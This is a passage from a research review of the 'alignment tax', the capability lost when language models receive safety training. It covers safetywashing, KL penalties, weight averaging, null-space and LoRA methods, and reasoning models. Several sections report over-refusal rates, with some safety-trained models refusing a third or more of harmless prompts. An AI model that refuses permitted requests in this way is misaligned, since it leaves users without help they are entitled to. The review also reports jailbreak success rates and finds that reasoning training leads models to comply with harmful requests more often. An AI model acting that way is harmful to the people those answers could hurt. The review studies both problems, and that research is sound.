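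To find the crossover, Amin divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score from one model size to the next. If HellaSwag rises by 10 points and TruthfulQA falls by 2, for example, the ratio is −0.2. The conflict ends when the ratio becomes positive. Amin estimates that this happens at 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion. In other model families, the crossover ranged from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, whose developers selected their training data more carefully, showed no conflict at any size tested.

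The Pythia estimate is weaker than it looks because its interval extends beyond the largest model in the family, and a correlation of −0.989 across all eight sizes leaves room for only a slight upturn at the largest sizes. A second family, OLMo, isn't the independent confirmation Amin presents it as, because Amin used OLMo's own scores to set the predicted boundary. OLMo's HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points between 1 and 7 billion parameters while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%. Amin extends the pattern to 34 recent models using a correlation of +0.72 between a programming test and a science test, neither of which measures truthfulness.

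The early conflict that Amin calls an "alignment tax" isn't a safety cost in the usual sense, since these models had received no safety training. It shows only that two properties can conflict in small models. The differences between model families are more informative. If good data can remove a conflict at 1 billion parameters that another family still has at 5 billion, size is only one way to remove it. Amin concedes that the comparison between Qwen generations doesn't separate the effect of data from the effects of other changes in training.

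### Do the tests measure safety or ability?

A conflict can also disappear because the safety test has become another test of ability. Ren and colleagues examined this possibility by scoring 26 chat models on twelve ability tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU and mathematics problems. They used principal component analysis to find the single combined score that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then adjusted every safety test so that a higher result meant a safer model, and calculated how closely each one followed the ability score.

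| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its conversational answers rate well | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
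| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. TruthfulQA scores correlate with general ability about as strongly as those two sections correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an increase in ability as progress on safety, and judge that about half the safety tests they examined allow it.

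Whether calibration appears to improve with accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which mixes accuracy with calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a formula that isolates calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. A developer who reported only the Brier score could therefore claim better calibration when the model had only become more accurate.

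The criticism applies directly to Amin's study. HellaSwag is one of the twelve tests in the ability score, and TruthfulQA correlates closely with that score, even in base models (69.7%). When HellaSwag and TruthfulQA results rise together in large models, both tests may simply be measuring ability. The improvement is still useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions gives better answers. But it would be an effect of greater ability, not evidence that a safety method had come to reduce general ability less.

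General ability isn't the whole explanation even for TruthfulQA scores. GPT-4's base model did much better than GPT-3.5 on general tests but only slightly better on TruthfulQA. The large improvement came after RLHF, though OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had entered the RLHF training data.

The criticism applies less to Anthropic's reversal. Bai and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF, so differences in ability between models cannot explain the gain. They also had crowdworkers judge harmfulness separately from the ability tests. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on the same model avoids the problem, but they argue that researchers abandon this rule once a bigger model offers an easier way to raise a popular score.

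The 26 models came from different developers, so the correlations mix the effects of ability with those of training choices. *aiXamine* (2026) reduced this problem by comparing sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Safety scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters. Above that, the choice of post-training mattered more. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found no significant link between the size of 17 models and their extra refusals of sensitive cultural questions (r = 0.169).

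Larger models are not reliably safer on safety tests whose scores don't track general ability. Canale's survey of earlier results cites one family of image-and-text models in which visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3% between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Over the same range, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. The evidence on jailbreaks is mixed. The conflict would have appeared to ease with growth if measured only by TruthfulQA, but to worsen if measured only by sycophancy.

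### An experiment to separate size from data and methods

The existing record can't show how much of the improvement came from size. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in data and safety training as well as general ability. Bai and colleagues used the same training procedure for models of every size, but the feedback suited the largest models best.

Canale proposes a cleaner design that starts with base models of at least five sizes, covering a hundredfold range and trained on the same data. Researchers would give each model the same kind of safety training until it reached a fixed rate of harmful answers, with a limit on refusals of harmless requests so that no model could pass by refusing everything. They would then measure how much ability each model had lost or gained. Canale has run only reduced versions of this design, and found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to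 reach a fixed level of safety changes with model size.

This would isolate the effect of size under one recipe. To compare it with the effects of data and methods, researchers would also need to train every model size on each combination of two pretraining datasets and two safety methods. Each model would need a helpful-only counterpart as its baseline, and feedback on its own answers instead of a larger model's. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with safety training increased in proportion to model size, to find out whether forgetting had only been delayed. The tests should include calibration and sycophancy as well as exam questions.

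Suppose a safety measure using the older data and method lowers general ability by 6 points at 1 billion parameters, 3 at 10 billion and 0 at 100 billion. If the other combinations of data and method gave the same three figures, the decline in the loss would be due to model size. If a newer method caused no loss at any size, with either dataset, the improvement would be due to the method. If the loss shrank with size in every combination but started lower with better data, developers could reduce it by using larger models or better data.

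Canale calculates that researchers with five model sizes would need to measure the effort required at each size to within about 11% to estimate the growth rate usefully. Since results vary between training runs, they would have to train several copies of every model. Pythia meets the requirement for shared data, but it stops at 12 billion parameters, about where Bai and colleagues saw the loss of general ability become a gain. Qwen2.5 extends to 72 billion, but its models also differ in architecture and training settings, so comparing them would not completely isolate the effect of size.

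## Can changes in training stop a model from forgetting?

Larger models don't reliably forget less, so researchers have also tried to prevent forgetting by changing the training. They have penalised models for drifting from their starting point, replayed old text, averaged old and new weights, and restricted safety updates to reduce interference with existing skills. Several of these methods recover most of the lost test scores, and the newest have done so while making small models much safer. They have not clearly stopped RLHF from narrowing the range of answers a model gives, which ordinary tests don't detect.

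### Why training for one skill damages another

A language model uses the same weights (another word for parameters) to translate French, count and answer a customer's question, so an adjustment that improves one behaviour can disturb the others. Pretraining on text of every kind pushes the weights towards a compromise that suits all of it. RLHF removes most of that pressure. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and the reward didn't fall if the model became worse at translating French.

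Training on the reward also moves the model away from its starting point. The reward model only predicts human judgement, so its score can keep rising after people stop finding the answers better, and the learning algorithm keeps changing the model for as long as the score rises. The further the model moves, the more of its earlier behaviour it is likely to lose.

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers subtract the penalty from the reward, so the model learns to maximise:

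r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The two π terms are the probabilities of that answer under the model in training and under the model at the start of reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer's probability has risen from 5% to 20%, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses about 0.14 points of reward. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers of the model in training.

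The penalty compares the two models only on prompts in the RLHF training set. It keeps the answers to those prompts close to the original ones, but does little to directly protect skills the prompts never require.

### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty, and their model still lost ability. It did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD (questions about a short passage), DROP (passages that require steps such as counting), HellaSwag and translation from French to English. Their remedy was to continue some of the original pretraining during RLHF. The new objective was:

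average of {r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]} + γ × average of log π_new(z)

- The first term, r(x, y), rewards answers that the reward model scores highly.
- The second is the KL penalty, measured from the model that had learned to imitate the contractors' answers.
- The third rewards the model for giving a high probability to z, a passage from the pretraining data. The number γ sets its weight, and γ = 0 gives ordinary RLHF.

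The mix reduced the performance losses on all these tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Contractors liked its answers about as much as before, although larger models trained with the mix did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

The team also tried a stronger KL penalty, which cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Measuring drift from GPT-3 instead of from the fine-tuned model gave similar results. This may be because the penalty, unlike pretraining text, doesn't exercise the old skills directly.

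Training the largest InstructGPT model with the mix took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

InstructGPT is weaker evidence about how much performance a model loses when it is trained to refuse, because its training put helpfulness first even when a customer asked for something harmful, and the finished model usually complied. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but had no advantage without that instruction and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be. The experiment shows that developers can recover much of the reading and translation performance lost to RLHF, but it doesn't show how much a model trained to refuse would have lost.

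### Averaging the old and new weights

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders often can't copy InstructGPT's remedy. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared that remedy with alternatives on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public. The researchers first taught the model to follow instructions, then applied a simple form of RLHF using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each, and the researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA on the selected answers.

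As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense scores rose at first, then fell. Stopping early preserved ability but meant a lower reward.

The researchers also tried penalising changes to the weights, training the model to match its earlier outputs, and training only a small set of added weights. All these methods reduced forgetting and all reduced the reward. The best trade-off in nearly every comparison came from simply averaging the model from before RLHF with the model from after it, one weight at a time:

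w_average = (1 − α) × w_before + α × w_after

For example, a model with only two weights might have values of 2.0 and 5.0 before RLHF and 3.0 and 1.0 after it. With α = 0.5, the averaged model has weights of 2.5 and 3.0. With α = 0.2, it has weights of 2.2 and 4.2, much closer to the model before RLHF. A developer can try many values of α after a single training run, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either original.

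The paper recommends α = 0.2 and reports that this reduces forgetting without hurting the reward. But by the paper's formula, that setting keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made, so it would be surprising if the reward didn't fall. A developer copying the method should check which of the two models the 0.2 applies to.

Averaging also beat a stronger KL penalty. Replaying pretraining text, as InstructGPT did, worked better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The replayed text made up about 0.13% of the pretraining tokens (words or pieces of words), or 1.6 billion out of 1.2 trillion, so it may have contained too little text for some skills.

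The researchers argue that averaging works because two models can rely on different clues. One may recognise a dog by its shape and another by its texture, and a model that uses both clues fails less often. The benefit is largest when the two models do similar tasks with different clues, and disappears when the tasks have nothing in common. Their proof covers a one-layer classifier, which is much simpler than a language model with 26 layers.

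They therefore looked for the same pattern in OpenLLaMA. The first layers of a network tend to handle basic features that every task needs, such as the representation of words. When the researchers averaged only layers 1 to 8 and left the rest as they were after RLHF, both the reward and the test scores improved.

This led them to a variant called *heterogeneous model averaging*, which divides the network into three blocks and gives each its own α, such as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.2 for all three. A search finds the combination with the highest reward while keeping the mean fixed. The variant beat ordinary averaging with all three of the RLHF algorithms they tried. Using six or nine blocks worked slightly less well, probably because the search fitted the reward too closely.

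On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger chat model, the variant raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and none of these tests measures harmlessness. The OpenLLaMA experiments combined helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward, so a model could have kept its reward while becoming more helpful and less safe. The researchers acknowledge that averaging reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

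### A geometric account of the cost

Young's theory can be used to predict when such methods will work. In the theory, the tax rate depends on the angle between the safety direction and the direction of an ability. The rate is 0 at 90° and 0.25 at 60°. Young represents the KL penalty as a budget that limits how far safety training can move the model.

The rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°. But if the ability is free to change, spending the whole one-unit budget on safety raises the ability by 0.5 units at 60° and lowers it by 0.5 units at 120°.

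For several abilities, Young defines a capability subspace containing every direction that combinations of them can produce. The overall rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection, or shadow, on that subspace. If safety is at 60° to both mathematics and translation, and those two are at right angles to each other, the rates add up to 0.5, and the model can gain only about 0.71 units of safety while preserving both abilities. If mathematics and translation point in similar directions, adding their rates counts their overlap twice.

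The theory also explains why averaging could be good but not optimal. Averaging moves the model along a straight line between its old and new versions, while the trade-off frontier is curved. Choosing a separate averaging ratio for each block of layers could bring the model closer to the frontier.

All this depends on strong assumptions. The model must represent safety and abilities as linear directions, and training must change the model so little that those directions don't move. The theory also uses one average shift to represent the effect of training on every input. Its predictions about model size assume that unrelated concepts overlap at random. A single safety direction may also be too simple, since telling a chemistry student's homework from a request for help with a dangerous compound could require several.

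Young proposes measuring the angles before safety training and using them to predict which abilities will decline. No published experiment appears to have tested such predictions. The closest evidence comes from *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for methods that alter a model's internal state while it answers. In one case study, two methods differed in how much they reduced the model's abilities, and the difference was consistent with how much each overlapped with ability directions. But *FaithSteer-BENCH* made this comparison afterwards, and describes such measurements as "informative but not decisive".

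### Steering safety updates away from existing skills

Two recent methods apply a similar idea to the weights. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematical and programming tasks through a model and record each layer's inputs. They then remove the part of every safety update that would change the layer's response to those inputs.

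A layer might receive two numbers, the second of which is always zero in ordinary tasks. Safety training can change the weight on the second number without affecting those tasks. If a dangerous request makes the second number non-zero, the layer responds differently than it did before the training. The unused directions form the *null space* of the recorded inputs.

In two small chat models, the method cut the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded from 7.5% to 0.2% (Llama3-8B) and from 13.8% to 0.5% (Qwen2.5-7B). Twelve of the fourteen ability scores changed by less than a point. The largest drop was 2.9 points, in Llama's instruction following on AlpacaEval, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 2.67. Young names mathematics and coding as the exceptions, but no score in either subject fell by more than 0.7 points.

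Niu and colleagues also compared the null-space method with the KL penalty. Training without either restraint made the models safe but damaged their abilities. Adding the KL penalty preserved the abilities but lost much of the safety, because it pulled the model back towards its less safe starting point. The null-space method largely avoided both problems. It also took less time per training step than the penalty, 85 seconds against 108 for Llama.

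The protection still covers only skills that resemble the recorded examples. It is also approximate, because real inputs use almost every direction at least slightly, so the researchers have to choose a cutoff for what counts as unused. Recording more examples preserved more ability but made the models less safe, so the trade-off remains. The tests also didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the safer models could be refusing more of those.

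The other method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction multiplies two thin tables with 65,536 numbers in total, so it can change the block's output in at most eight independent directions. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, used LoRA to train chat models on 4,000 examples of safe responses to jailbreaks. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. These were the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

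| Safety training | Successful jailbreaks on WildJailbreak | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model's | 40.05% | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 60.4 |
| All weights, safety and general data | 16.25% | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 70.2 |

LoRA beat the mixture of safety and general data on both measures. It preserved nearly ten more points in mathematics than training all the weights on safety data alone, but many more jailbreaks succeeded. The Qwen results therefore don't show how much ability LoRA would preserve at equal safety.

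The comparison is closer to equal on Llama3.1-8B, where jailbreaks succeeded 0.45% of the time after LoRA and 0.05% after training all the weights on safety data alone. The MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 53.5 with LoRA, but to 9.3 with full training. Forgetting probably doesn't explain all of that drop, because Mou and colleagues found that the fully trained models often refused harmless instructions. LoRA worked less well on Mistral-7B, whose scores on MMLU and the conversation test MT-Bench fell by 5–6%. Young describes the LoRA losses as "within 1%", which is too favourable.

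Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to the direction of its weight changes. These were larger than the changes from full training in most layers, but overlapped much less with the main directions of the original weights. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training.

Other results suggest that safety doesn't occupy a separate part of the model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that updates from useful and harmful training overlapped more than updates from alignment and harmful training, even though alignment and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), forcing the safety update further from the original weights reduced safety until the researchers made the update larger. Safety updates can often avoid disrupting existing skills, but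 these findings make it less likely that developers can always separate safety from skills completely.

### The loss of variety

About 57% of the requests in InstructGPT's data were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a user may want several different answers. The ability tests used for averaging, null-space training and LoRA mostly score one answer at a time, so a model could pass them while giving everyone nearly the same story. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), the standard early measurement of this loss of variety, found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only to imitate examples, but their outputs were significantly less varied.

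The KL penalty does not prevent this, because even a small difference in reward can remove most of the variety. In theory, the model that best satisfies the penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose two story ideas start out equally likely and receive rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the first becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, so the model produces it 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, that rises to 98%.

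Newer models differ widely in how much variety their answers lose in training. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled several answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped them by meaning. All the answers meant the same thing on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B, and on 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. The share was only 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a model trained with the Tulu 3 method, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably cause the collapse. The Qwen comparison covers all the training after the base version, so it can't show how much of the loss came from safety training.

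Less variety in a model's answers can create a safety problem. One way to detect a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This check fails if the model repeats one answer whether or not it is right.

Some uniformity is desirable, since a mathematics problem with one solution should get the same answer every time. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore counts only the differences that matter for each kind of task. By this measure, further alignment training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't reduce variety and sometimes increased it. But that model had already gone through alignment training, so it may have lost variety before the experiment. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) still cites several papers from 2025 and 2026 on the loss of variety, including *Base models beat aligned models at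 randomness and creativity*.

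## Did the cost return when models learned to reason at length?

By 2024, developers could recover most of the ability that chat models lost in RLHF, for instance by replaying old text during training or averaging weights. OpenAI then released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone can download, in January 2025. The earlier success did not carry over to reasoning models at first. Training models to reason at length weakened their earlier safety training, and early attempts to restore it destroyed much of the new reasoning ability. Later methods removed most of that loss in small open models, but several of the repaired models refuse many more harmless requests.

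### Why training for reasoning weakened refusals

Developers build reasoning models from finished chat models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Developers then train the chat model on long worked solutions, or reward it for reaching correct answers. The chat model already refuses dangerous requests, but it partly forgets how to refuse because the new training consists of problems to solve, which strengthens its habit of completing tasks and gives it no practice at refusing.

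Training a model to reason can damage its safety even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the damage with 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all because a science question mentioned the poison ricin, so removing harmful examples would not solve the problem. Restricting changes to the weights often fails too, according to *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, because learning to reason takes longer training and larger changes than ordinary fine-tuning. Developers have usually accepted the damage and added safety again afterwards.

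Writing out its reasoning can also make a model less safe when its weights stay the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on and off. Models of all four sizes gave unsafe final answers to harmful requests more often with reasoning on. The rate rose from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion, though the second increase could be chance. Latif and colleagues consider it plausible, but haven't confirmed, that once a model begins working out how to do something, it is more inclined to finish than to refuse.

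They also compared two versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that started from the same base model. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the reasoning version 7.6% and the chat version 3.9%. The reasoning and chat versions had different training data, so long reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them.

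### The first measurements of the loss

For *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology took three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. They tried two datasets:

- DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a fixed thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal.
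- SafeChain pairs each request with several paragraphs of reasoning about why it is a problem, written by a larger DeepSeek model, and then a refusal.

They then asked 1,000 harmful questions and tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). These were the results for a model called s1.1-32B:

| Stage | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
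|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the chat model. SafeChain did worst on another of the three models, LIMO-32B, whose GPQA score fell by 8 points while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

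These losses came from a crude form of training that changed every weight and included no reasoning problems. Similar training had also badly damaged one of Mou and colleagues' chat models, so reasoning models may not be unusually fragile. *Safety Tax* also cautions that its results may not apply to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1's safety stage.

### Safety reasoning borrowed from a larger model

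*SafeChain* had reported that its data improved safety and even raised some reasoning scores, but the full dataset of 40,000 examples may be larger than it needs to be. *R1-ACT* (2025) compared training on the full set with training on 1,000 examples, using small models that had learned to reason by imitating R1. After the full set, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 62.3% of the time and scored 62.0 on reasoning. After the smaller set, it gave safe answers 66.4% of the time and scored 67.1. The extra examples also reduced both safety and reasoning in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

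The STAR-1 dataset has only 1,000 examples. To produce them, a larger model reasoned about each request using written safety policies, and another model rated the results so that the developers could keep the best. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 15,000 examples written by R1 itself and reported that the model became much better at refusing harmful requests without getting worse at reasoning.

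Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tested all three approaches on the 7-billion-parameter version of R1. They measured safe responses on two sets of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and refusals on three sets of harmless ones:

| Safety training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | 59.3% | 2.0% |
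| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1% | 64.7% |

RealSafe-R1 may have preserved reasoning, but it refuses harmless requests. STAR-1 does too, and it also lowered the model's average on mathematics, programming and general knowledge from 65.5 to 61.5. SafeChain refuses few harmless requests because it changes the model's behaviour very little. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise reports that SafeChain gives limited protection.

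### Safety data in the model's own words

In *Safety Tax*, training on SafeChain lowered one model's GPQA score by only 1 point, compared with 7 and 8 points for the other two. That model had learned to reason from DeepSeek's text, and a DeepSeek model had also written SafeChain, so the researchers suspected that training on familiar text does less damage.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the example text more probable. If the model would already phrase a refusal much as the example does, training mainly has to change whether it refuses. If another model wrote the example, training also adjusts the weights to fit unfamiliar phrasing and habits of reasoning, including weights that the model uses for mathematics.

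The theory in *ThinkSafe* expresses this with the KL divergence. Let p be the model's original distribution of answers to a prompt, and p⁺ the same distribution after a safety filter has removed the unsafe ones. If researchers train the model towards some other distribution r, which contains only safe answers, then:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

Here α is the probability that the model's original answer passes the filter. The first term is the unavoidable divergence from giving up unsafe answers, about 1.61 if α is 0.2. The second term is zero if the researchers use the model's own safe answers. If the model has two safe answers that it gives equally often, and a teacher model gives one of them 90% of the time, imitating the teacher adds about 0.37 to the divergence without making the model safer.

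A model that complies with most harmful requests writes few refusals to learn from. ThinkSafe therefore adds an instruction telling the model that the prompt is harmful and to refuse it. The model writes its own reasoning and refusal, and a safety classifier discards unsafe results. ThinkSafe then trains the model on the remaining examples without the instruction, together with the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts. The instruction changes the wording of refusals somewhat, so the second term doesn't quite reach zero.

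Each cell below gives the figures before and after ThinkSafe. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the reasoning score is the average of four tests.

| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals on XSTest | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7% → 28.7% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5 → 77.2 |
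| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1 → 78.4 |

This is the best evidence that a small reasoning model can go through safety training with almost no loss of reasoning ability. It is weaker evidence that safety training improves reasoning. All six safety methods in the comparison raised the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning score, mainly by adding 7 to 11 points on GPQA, so almost any fine-tuning may have changed how the model handled that test.

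The researchers also exchanged training data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it trained on safety data from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with half a point when it trained on its own. Data from a different model was also harder for it to predict. Perplexity, which roughly measures how many equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, was 7.35 on STAR-1's examples and 1.55 on ThinkSafe's. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) has since used ThinkSafe as the starting point for another method.

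Developers can also have the model rewrite existing safety examples in its own words, a method called *distribution-grounded refinement*. They keep the original example if the new version is too long or only comments on the task. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, training all the weights. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the reasoning score of s1.1-7B from 57.8 to 18.5, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7. The model's safety score was 99.5% with the originals and 96.3% with the rewritten examples. In another test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples increased from 0% to 100%.

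Rewriting the data reduced the loss in reasoning in the larger s1.1-32B but did not eliminate it. The model's reasoning score fell from 68.4 to 60.1 with the rewritten data and to 47.0 with the original data. With the rewritten data, it also resisted fewer jailbreaks on WildJailbreak (82.0% against 91.6%), so some of the recovered reasoning came from giving up some safety.

### Smaller changes to the weights

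Low-rank updates (LoRA) protect reasoning by limiting how the weights can change, whatever the training data. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* tested them on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had done the most damage. A rank-1 update, which is limited to a single direction, made models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as full training did. Reasoning stayed close to its original level, with slight drops for the 14-billion-parameter model in programming and the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME. In most layers of the largest model, full training had changed the weights in roughly 40 to 100 directions, far more than safety seems to need.

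The paper's theory uses a simplified linear model to explain when this should work. The damage to an existing ability is at most about:

(unneeded directions in the update) ÷ (directions over which the ability is spread)

An update with 4 unneeded directions could therefore destroy up to a quarter of an ability spread evenly over 16 directions, but only about 3% of one spread over 120. If reasoning is the more complex ability, it should survive better than simple instruction following. As the theory predicts, low-rank training gave a poor trade-off on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. But Mou and colleagues had good results with larger chat models, so the model's small size could also explain the poor trade-off.

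These tests used plain harmful questions and no jailbreaks. ThinkSafe trained Qwen3-8B on DirectRefusal with a different low-rank set-up. The model's reasoning score didn't fall, but its refusals on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 37.6%. A low-rank update can therefore protect reasoning without teaching the model which requests to refuse.

Xie and colleagues combined low-rank training with rewritten data. The safety score of s1.1-7B rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its reasoning score rose from 57.8 to 59.2. The comparison run, which used the original data, is suspicious because its three main safety scores were identical to those of the untrained model. That training apparently had no effect, so the comparison can't show how much the rewriting contributed.

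### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

A checkable reward comes from a simple rule, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a program to see if it works. In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues use such rewards for mathematics and programming, and train on safety at the same time. Their safety rewards are checkable only in a looser sense, because GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the whole response is harmless, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. Human graders agreed with GPT-4o 90–94% of the time.

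At each step, the method calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

new g_s = g_s − min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² × g_r

For example, suppose g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the formula changes g_s to (0, 2), which no longer conflicts with reasoning. The guarantee is approximate and covers only abilities that the chosen reasoning problems exercise.

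The average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 65.8 to 94.3 in the 14-billion-parameter model. The general ability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in the smaller model and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 in the larger. Sun and colleagues describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated, but the smaller model solved 10 fewer of the 166 programming problems on LiveCodeBench, a drop of 6 percentage points. Without the correction to g_s, it would have solved two fewer still, so the correction made little difference on that test.

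The headline scores also leave out over-refusal. They match the scores of a version of the model that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, still well above the original model's 4.7%, and lowered the score on the two sets of harmful prompts from 99.0% to 96.1%.

Latif and colleagues needed only 30 training prompts to reduce unsafe responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. At each step, they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, moved its weights towards the copies that scored best, and pulled them back towards their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the 10.5% of the chat model it was built from, and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems than before. This was a single training run, and the same AI judge scored responses in both training and testing.

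### How much of the cost remains

The low-rank fix appeared just four months after *Safety Tax*, and generating ThinkSafe's data and training the smallest Qwen3 model on it took about three hours. For reasoning scores in models with up to 14 billion parameters, the record fits Berg's view that costs come from immature methods. The evidence on over-refusal is less settled, because among the methods with published figures, only ThinkSafe combined large safety gains with few refusals of harmless prompts.

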